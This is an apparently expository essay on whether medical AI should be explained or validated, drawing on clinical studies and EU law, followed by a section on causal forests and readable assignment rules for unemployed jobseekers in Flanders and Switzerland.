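Heat maps reveal little about why a region matters, so other forms of explanation might do better. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) tested one such form, a list of the most important features, on a problem close to the sepsis alert. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. An AI system's recommendation strongly influenced the doses, but adding the list did not increase that influence. How useful doctors said they found the explanation also had no clear relation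 to how much it changed their prescriptions. A hospital that surveys its staff about an explanation tool would therefore learn very little about the tool's effects.

In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (2025), Hur and colleagues found that doctors moved further towards a model's advice when it came with an explanation. They asked 63 surgeons and physicians how much blood to prepare for operations, before and after seeing the advice. They scored each doctor's shift towards the advice from 0 (no shift) to 1 (all the way). The average was 0.50 with the advice alone, 0.61 with a chart of Shapley values, and 0.73 with the chart and an explanation in clinical language.

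This is good news only if the model's advice is good. The study measured whether doctors followed the model and how they felt about it, so it cannot show whether they would have noticed a mistake. Together with the results of Jabbour and colleagues, the finding is a little worrying, because a persuasive explanation could make doctors follow a bad model more closely.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) tested two ways of explaining AI advice to 220 physicians who read chest X-rays. Some saw the relevant area marked on the image, and others saw a similar image from an earlier patient. When the advice was correct, accuracy was 92.8% with the marked area and 85.3% with the comparison image. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1% respectively, so the marked area did not protect physicians from incorrect advice.

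The most encouraging results come from skin cancer diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda et al., 2025), 76 dermatologists judged images of moles with help from a system that named the features dermatologists look for and marked where it had found them. Their accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than with a system that gave no reasons. An earlier study by the same group found that such explanations raised confidence but not accuracy, so the benefit is still uncertain. It is plausible, though, because a dermatologist can look at the marked spot and see whether the feature is there. A doctor can check a claim about pulse or blood pressure in the same way, but cannot check whether a fast pulse should add 0.8 of a point to a patient's score.

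Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI. Doctors who received correct recommendations from a language model averaged 85% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received recommendations with deliberate errors in half of the cases averaged 73%. The trial did not compare answers with and without reasons, but it is relevant to Article 26, which requires hospitals to give oversight to trained people, because these doctors were trained and free to ignore the advice.

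### The argument for validation over explanation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine should care more about whether a system works than about whether anyone can explain it:

1. Doctors already use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism, and lithium helped people with bipolar disorder long before there was a good theory of why.
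2. Careful studies of the results justify this.
3. Plausible theories have often led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful.
4. So a hospital should demand evidence of accuracy and reliability, and should not reject a better model because it is opaque.

The first three premises are hard to deny, but the comparison with drugs implies a stricter standard for AI than it first appears to. Doctors trust a drug because trials showed that patients who took it did better. Most studies of medical AI, including the Michigan one, compare predictions with old records and cannot show whether patients benefit. Aspirin also works much the same in Michigan and Cleveland, whereas a prediction model can fail when it is used at a hospital with different patients or data-recording habits. If London's argument is right, it supports trials and repeated local checks, which many hospitals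 do not carry out.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticize the explanations themselves in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*. If a heat map highlights part of a lung with a cloudy patch, a doctor will naturally assume that the model responded to the patch. But it may have responded to the edge of the heart or to something no human would notice, because the heat map shows which area mattered and not which feature in it. Ghassemi and colleagues think such methods can help developers find faults across many cases, but they don't think doctors should rely on them for a single patient.

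Babic and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion about regulation in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They argue that a post-hoc explanation gives doctors only the appearance of understanding and does little to make anyone accountable. They want regulators to require evidence of safety and effectiveness, including clinical trials where appropriate, rather than insist on explanations.

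*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2024) reports a trial of 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals. The 45 wards switched on a sepsis alert in random order, so the researchers could compare patients before and after the alert was introduced. After adjusting for other differences, they found that patients on wards with the alert had a 15% lower relative risk of dying in hospital within 90 days.

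The alert was a simple rule that warned staff if a patient had at least two of three signs: 22 or more breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and an altered mental state. Staff can understand this rule without a heat map. The trial shows that hospitals can sometimes have both good evidence and a readable method. It does not show that the rule's simplicity saved lives, because it compared the alert with no alert, not with a complex model.

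### What validation can miss: asthma and pneumonia

The best-known reply to these arguments comes from a pneumonia project in the 1990s, which Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a method that produced readable rules had learned from the same data that asthma lowers the risk of dying.

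In those records, it really did. Hospitals knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, so they often sent them straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. Invented numbers show the trap:

| Patients | Deaths per 100 with the care they received | Deaths per 100 if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5 | 25 |
| Without asthma | 10 | 12 |

A model trained on the first column would put people with asthma in the safest group, and a hospital that followed it would send home the patients who most need treatment. Testing the model on more records would not reveal the mistake, because the model would predict 5 deaths in 100 and the records would show 5. Another hospital's records would probably match the prediction too, because that hospital would also treat asthma patients intensively.

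The team decided not to use the neural network because it could have learned the same pattern without anyone being able to see it. They worried more about similar patterns they had not found than about asthma, which they now knew about. Caruana and colleagues later analysed the data with an earlier form of the model type that Amsterdam chose for Smart Check. This model had a separate, visible term for asthma, which doctors could remove or correct, and it was about as accurate as the complex models in the comparison.

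This is a strong objection to relying on accuracy in old records, but a weaker one to London's position if validation includes trials, because a trial that sent patients home on the model's advice would have exposed the error. Some patients with asthma might have died in that trial, though, and reading the model first is a much safer way to find the error.

The case offers little support for post-hoc explanations on the ward, either. A readable model revealed the problem to researchers who were looking for faults. A chart of Shapley values for one patient might also have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk, and an alert doctor might have objected. But participants in the study by Jabbour and colleagues had a similar chance to catch a biased model and mostly did not. It therefore seems best for developers, hospital committees and notified bodies to examine how a model works before anyone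 uses it, and for the hospital to keep measuring results afterwards.

### What patients need in order to contest or consent

London, Ghassemi and Babic are mainly concerned with whether patients get good care. A patient can also have a claim to an explanation when care is good on average, because it still fails some patients.

In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that patients should be able to contest a diagnosis made with AI. They say this requires information about the data the system used, its possible biases, how well it performs, and how the work was divided between the system and the health professionals. Only part of this information is an explanation in the sense of the Dun and Bradstreet ruling. Validation provides the information on bias and performance, so on this view patients need both the explanation and the validation that the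 two sides are arguing over.

The man on the ward could use all four. He might find a wrong entry in the data. He would learn from the performance figures that most alerts are false, so he could ask whether the doctor knew that and looked for other evidence before she gave him a drug with known risks. He would learn from the division of work whether she examined him properly or just confirmed the alert.

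Few patients who consent to antibiotics would expect to approve every calculation that led the doctor to consider them. A doctor who has examined the patient can usually give medical reasons that don't depend on the software. Consent is more difficult when she can't, such as when a model recommends against an operation because of a pattern in a scan that no surgeon can see. The surgeon can honestly tell the patient only that the model recommends against it and how often it has been right. That may be enough for the patient to make a sensible choice, as it is with a drug whose mechanism is unknown, but only if the patient is told both that the advice came from a model and how accurate it has been. For most diagnostic devices, the AI Act does not give patients a right to either piece of information.

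Emergency triage patients have the stronger position under Article 86. A useful answer to somebody who waited too long might read:

> Our software suggested that you could safely wait two hours, mainly because your pulse and temperature were normal. The nurse agreed, but she did not enter your chest pain in the system. Last year, about 2 in 100 patients the software put in this group needed urgent treatment.

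The patient can see what went wrong in her case from the first two sentences, and she can learn from the third how often the software is wrong about patients like her. Article 86 does not clearly require the third sentence, but a hospital that monitors the tool as Article 26 requires should be able to calculate that error rate.

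## Causal machine learning in economics and policy: from estimate to decision

The pneumonia models and Austria's jobseeker model predicted what would happen to people under the usual arrangements. They did not estimate what difference hospital care or a training course would make. Economists now use machine learning to estimate such differences directly, mostly to judge whether a programme works. An employment office could also use the estimates to decide who gets a place, which EU law treats very differently from evaluating the programme.

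### What a causal forest estimates

Economists define an effect by imagining two outcomes for each person. Y(1) is what happens to a jobseeker if she takes a course, measured for example in months of work, and Y(0) is what happens if she doesn't. The conditional average treatment effect is the average difference between the two among people with the same recorded characteristics:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

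E means the expected value, X stands for characteristics such as age and work history, and x is one particular set of values for them. If 35-year-olds with an apprenticeship work 14 months on average with the course and 11 without it, their τ(x) is 3 months.

Few people match on every characteristic, so researchers need a way to find people who are similar enough. The causal forest, which Wager and Athey introduced in 2018, learns from the data which similarities matter. Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Transparency challenges in policy evaluation with causal machine learning*, describe the usual version, which works roughly like this:

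1. Two preliminary models predict each person's chance of taking the course and her outcome. The method subtracts both predictions from what actually happened, to remove differences that her characteristics already explain.
2. The computer builds thousands of decision trees on random parts of the data. At each branch it looks for the question that best separates people with larger effects from people with smaller ones.
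3. One part of the data shapes each tree and another part supplies the estimates. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of ticket inspections, explains that this separation, called honesty, guards against mistaking chance patterns for real ones.
4. For a new jobseeker, the forest gives each person in the data a weight that depends on how often the two end up in the same final branch.
5. It then compares trained and untrained people using those weights.

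Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist (2026), in *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, give the last step as

τ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(Wᵢ − W̄)(Yᵢ − Ȳ) / Σ αᵢ(Wᵢ − W̄)²

where αᵢ is person i's weight, Wᵢ is 1 if that person took the course and 0 otherwise, Yᵢ is the outcome, and W̄ and Ȳ are weighted averages. Without the adjustment in step 1, this fraction is just the weighted average outcome of the trained people minus that of the untrained. With it, W and Y are what remains after the subtraction.

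### An effect that nobody can observe

A hospital can check a sepsis prediction by waiting to see whether the patient develops sepsis, but nobody can check the effect of a training course on one jobseeker, because her outcome can be observed with the course or without it, but not both.

Researchers can only compare groups. The comparison is fair if they have recorded everything that influenced both who took the course and how people fared afterwards, a condition called unconfoundedness. A randomised trial ensures unconfoundedness by design, but with ordinary records researchers have to assume it. *United in Currency, Divided in Growth* (2026), which applies causal forests to countries that adopted the euro, notes that the method still depends on this assumption.

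*Splitting the Difference* (Ihlo and Behr, 2026) gives an example with six people in which the treatment has no effect. Three have an outcome of 0.5 and three have 1.5, whether or not they are treated. Two of the three treated people are in the high group, so a simple comparison shows an effect of one third. Splitting the six by the feature that marks the high group would correct this. The original causal forest instead splits on another feature because that produces a bigger difference in estimated effects, with 0.5 for four people and zero for the other two. The resulting tree is easy to read but wrongly shows that the treatment affects some people.

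Ihlo and Behr's own algorithm labels each split as either correcting such a bias or reflecting a real difference in effect. The adjustment in step 1 addresses the same problem differently. Neither can correct for unrecorded factors such as motivation, so an explanation can describe exactly how a forest produced an estimate of three extra months of work even if the true effect is zero.

### Explaining an evaluation: the returns to education

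Rehill and Biddle distinguish two reasons for wanting transparency. The first is accountability, so that people affected by a policy can find mistakes or injustice in the analysis behind it and hold someone responsible. The second is usability, so that analysts and officials can understand what causes the effects and spot faults in the model.

Researchers tested the available tools on Australian survey data covering 15,360 people and 34 background characteristics. They wanted to know how much another year of education adds to income, which matters to a government considering raising the school leaving age. A forest of 50,000 trees estimated the average gain at $5,753. The researchers treat this result as a demonstration because the data probably lack some important characteristics.

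| Tool | What it showed | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Men, the middle-aged and people whose parents had high-status jobs gained more | It is uncertain whether they are valid for a causal forest |
| Variable importance, based on how often and how early the trees use a feature | Date of birth accounted for 52% and sex for 8% | It doesn't show who gains or loses |
| A single tree in place of the forest | Every step behind an estimate | Its estimates differed from the forest's by more than 50% on average |
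| A linear regression summarising how the effect varies | Women gained $2,954 less per year of education than men | It misses curves and most combinations of features |

The regression also showed that people born later gained less. In the Shapley values, middle-aged people gained the most and both younger and older people gained less, a pattern that a straight line cannot represent. The two results came from different software and forests of different sizes, so the comparison is rough, but an official who saw only the regression could have badly misjudged the gain for older people.

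A tree trained to imitate the forest did much better than an ordinary single tree and about as well as a forest of 100 trees. Rehill and Biddle still thought the loss of accuracy too high in this case. As a test, they also shuffled the years of education among the people, which should remove any effect, and the estimate fell to $9. Shuffling incomes gave −$716. Chance could explain this result, but it made them less confident in one of the preliminary models.

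The doubt about Shapley values arises because the fast way of calculating them for forests requires predictions that are sums over separate trees, whereas a causal forest pools the weights from all its trees before estimating an effect. Patinier and colleagues get around this by estimating an effect within each tree, averaging the results, and dividing the average into contributions from single features and pairs of features. They prove that, under standard assumptions and with enough data, the contribution of a feature irrelevant to the effect shrinks to zero. This removes one of Rehill and Biddle's objections, but the estimates still depend on unconfoundedness.

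On accountability, Rehill and Biddle focus more on the official who uses a causal forest than on the forest itself. If a minister raised the school leaving age because of the regression alone, critics would need to examine the regression and her reasoning, but could ignore the forest's 50,000 trees. This argument is convincing for a policy that applies to everyone, but much less so if an office acts on the estimates one person at a time, which they call "prescriptive analysis". In 2023 they knew of no government doing this and did not think any should.

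### Training the unemployed in Flanders

The employment service in Flanders, Belgium's Dutch-speaking region, was more interested. Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (2019), in *Priority to unemployed immigrants?*, report that it was very willing to use these methods both to evaluate programmes and to assign people to them. It supplied records on about 60,000 people aged 21 to 55 who had lost their jobs between December 2014 and June 2016. The researchers used 54 characteristics of each person, including work history, sickness, knowledge of Dutch and country of birth, and measured employment over the 30 months after a programme began.

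| Programme | Participants | Average effect on months in work |
|---|---|---|
| Vocational training of under 6 months | 1,305 | +3.4 |
| Vocational training of 6 to 10 months | 1,220 | +1.0 |
| Orientation training, to help people choose an occupation | 1,115 | −1.4 |

Orientation training reduced participants' total time in work because they found fewer jobs in the first year and a half, but by the end of the period they were slightly more likely to be in work than they would have been without training. Short vocational training added 5.8 months of work for people born outside Belgium and 2.1 months for people born there.

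Cockx and colleagues checked for hidden differences between participants and others by estimating the "effect" of the training on an earlier spell of unemployment, which the training could not have influenced. The estimates were close to zero, which supports unconfoundedness but does not prove it. Estimates for individuals were still much less certain than the averages. For short vocational training, 99% of the individual estimates were positive, but only about 34% were statistically significant.

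The caseworkers' own assignments did no better than a lottery would have done, at 16.1 months of work either way. The researchers therefore simulated other assignments with the same number of places. One followed the forest's estimates for each person. Another used a policy tree, a short series of questions that a computer chooses to maximise the estimated benefit. With three questions, the tree gave this rule:

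| Jobseeker | Programme |
|---|---|
| Aged about 28 or younger | None |
| Older, born outside the eastern EU, speaks no Dutch | Orientation |
| Older, born outside the eastern EU, speaks some Dutch | None |
| Older, born in the eastern EU, worked in Belgium for up to 9 of the past 24 months | Short vocational training |
| Older, born in the eastern EU, worked there for longer | Longer vocational training |

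The opaque rule would have increased time in work by about 19% for the people it moved to a different option, and the tree would have increased it by 15% for the people it moved. When reductions in unemployment are also counted, the tree kept about 70% of the opaque rule's gain, and a tree with four questions kept nearly 80%.

The rule is easy to explain, but the explanation would cause an outcry, because a 40-year-old born in Ghent would learn that he could have had vocational training if he had been born in Romania. Cockx and colleagues acknowledge that using country of birth may be legally or politically unacceptable, and suggest excluding such features and searching for a new rule. The forest also relied heavily on country of birth, but a jobseeker assigned by the opaque rule could not have seen this.

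The four-question tree sends some older jobseekers to the longer training only if they became unemployed in December 2014, the first month in the data. No future jobseeker could meet this condition. An official reading the tree would remove it at once, but a similar condition could go unnoticed in a forest.

### Where evaluation ends

The Flemish study was entirely evaluation, including the simulated assignments, because it did not change how any jobseeker was treated. The GDPR makes such work fairly easy. Article 5 treats statistical research as compatible with the purpose for which an office first collected its data, so the office can study old case files. Article 89 lets EU or national law restrict some rights, including access and correction, where they would seriously hamper the work. Britain's statistics authority describes similar exemptions in British law (UKSA, 2018).

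In return, researchers must have safeguards, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 156 UK GDPR* singles out data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than necessary. This can conflict with unconfoundedness, since leaving out sickness records, for instance, could bias the estimates. Researchers can therefore defend using a long list of characteristics, but they should be able to say what each one is for.

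*Recital 162*, as reproduced by activemind.legal, defines statistical results as aggregate data and excludes using them, or the personal data behind them, for "measures or decisions regarding any particular natural person". Article 89 does not include Article 22 among the rights that lawmakers may restrict, so an office cannot avoid Article 22 by calling its assignments statistics.

Article 2(6) of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, contains a separate exemption for systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25* gives respect for the freedom of science as a reason. The exemption clearly covers a university study. A ministry's in-house evaluation is less obviously scientific research, but this hardly matters because estimating a programme's overall effect is not among the high-risk uses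 in Annex III.

Point 3(a) of Annex III, however, covers systems that decide access to vocational training institutions or assign people to them, and point 5(a) may also apply if the course is an essential public service. An estimate of how much a course would help a jobseeker also predicts her economic prospects, which is profiling, so the provider could not use the exemption in Article 6(3). Under the GDPR, Article 22 applies if the employment office draws strongly on the estimate and the result significantly affects her. A significant effect is likely in Flanders, where unemployed people have to accept the programmes they are offered.

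The change from one to the other can happen without any change to the model:

| Step | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate an average effect | The course adds 3.4 months of work | Evaluation |
| Estimate effects for groups | It adds more for people born abroad | Evaluation |
| Simulate a rule on old records | The rule would have kept 70% of the gain | Evaluation |
| Adopt a general rule | The course is open to people over 28 | Policy-making |
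| Apply the model or rule to a current jobseeker | She gets a place | Assignment |

An evaluation becomes a decision about a person at the last step, when the employment office uses a current jobseeker's data to decide what happens to her. A caseworker who looks up her estimate in the research file has already taken that step. The step before it, writing an eligibility rule from the estimates, is harder to classify. Governments have long used statistics to write such rules, and a ministry that opens a course to everyone over 28 isn't making a decision about any particular person. But a rule with hundreds of branches, some covering only one or two people, would be hard to distinguish from a set of individual decisions.

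Readable rules can also leave a gap in legal protection. If software applies the Flemish tree, the arguments about Austria's regression apply to it as well. But if a caseworker printed the three questions and went through them by hand, Article 22 would probably not apply, because nothing at that point is automated, and the AI Act might not either. The jobseeker would then depend on national rules about giving reasons, although she could at least read the rule.

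In every case, she can check the facts recorded about her but not the estimated effect. Neither she nor the office can show that a course would have helped her more than the forest estimated.

### How much a readable rule costs

Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, compared assignment rules using records of 64,262 people who were unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. They estimated how many of the next 31 months people would spend in work:

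| Rule | Months in work |
|---|---|
| What caseworkers did | 14.53 |
| A computer course for everyone | 17.87 |
| A readable tree that doesn't use sex or nationality | 17.88 |
| An opaque rule | 18.17 |

The readable tree achieves 92% of the opaque rule's gain over what the caseworkers did, but only 3% of its gain over sending everyone on the computer course, which does almost as well as the tree. The loss from using a readable rule therefore looks small only when the comparison is with the caseworkers. The simulations also assumed unlimited places, although only about a quarter of these people had taken part in any programme. The Flemish figures are a better guide for an office that has to ration places.

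As in Amsterdam, leaving out sex and nationality did not make the results independent of them. The researchers gave Swiss men, Swiss women, foreign men and foreign women different cutoffs, and drew lots for some people exactly at a cutoff. This reduced the association between the results and these traits from 0.27 to 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1, with almost no loss of employment. The office could still explain the result to a jobseeker, but the reasons might include her sex, her nationality and the outcome of a draw.

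Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, calculates how much profit a retailer would lose by using a readable rule to decide which households receive a $10 discount. The retailer had previously mailed the discount to randomly chosen households. A rule short enough to state in one sentence earned 7.5% less profit, or 23 cents less per customer, than the best opaque rule. Zhang calls this difference the "cost of explanation" and assumes that the GDPR requires rules of this kind. The Court of Justice has not held that it does, and missing a $10 discount would rarely be significant enough for Article 22. The calculation is still useful, and a public agency could use it to measure the loss in jobs instead of profit.

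Zhang also shows that searching directly for the best readable rule works better than building an opaque rule and simplifying it. A likely reason is that a simplified copy uses some of its few branches to match estimates that don't affect who is selected. *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints* (2026) supports this with experiments suggesting that simple copies can reproduce much of an opaque model's decisions, and that errors matter most near the cutoff, where they change who gets the treatment.

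### Are six jobs worth a rule people can read?

Suppose an employment office has 1,000 jobseekers. A course raises the chance of finding a job by 10 percentage points for 400 of them and lowers it by 2 points for the other 600, perhaps because they stop applying while they attend.

| Rule | Selected from the 400 | Selected from the 600 | Extra jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train everyone | 400 | 600 | 40 − 12 = 28 |
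| Perfect targeting | 400 | 0 | 40 |
| A readable rule | 350 | 50 | 35 − 1 = 34 |

The readable rule leads to six fewer jobs than perfect targeting. It assigns 100 people wrongly, and nobody can tell who they are. Fifty would have benefited but don't get a place, which loses five jobs, and the other 50 take a course that harms their chances, which loses one.

Perfect targeting isn't possible in practice, though, because it requires knowing effects that nobody can observe. An actual forest would also make mistakes. If it selected 370 people from the first group and 30 from the second, it would produce 36.4 extra jobs, and the readable rule would produce two to three fewer. The office would struggle to confirm even a difference of six jobs. If it tried each rule on a separate group of 1,000 people, and about half of them found work, chance alone would typically produce a gap of around 22 jobs.

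Analysts can estimate these numbers, but their training gives them no special authority to weigh jobs against people's ability to understand and challenge a decision. The office's managers know what the course costs, but they may care most about their placement figures. Jobseekers have a strong claim to be consulted, as benefit recipients were in Amsterdam, because they bear the consequences of either choice. For a jobseeker whose group is not yet known, the readable rule lowers the chance of work by at most 0.6 of a percentage point on average. Many might accept that in return for a rule they can check.

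Parliament should probably make the final decision. An office that wants software to assign people will usually need a law authorising it under Article 22(2), since it has no contract with jobseekers and their consent means little when their benefits are at stake. That law could require the office to publish how many jobs it expects from its best readable rule and from its best opaque one, with the margin of error, much as Rudin proposed for accuracy. When the estimated gap is only six jobs and uncertain, the readable rule seems the better choice. If the gap for another course were 60 jobs, the readable rule would be hard to justify to the people left without work, and parliament might reasonably accept an opaque rule with regular trials and an independent auditor.
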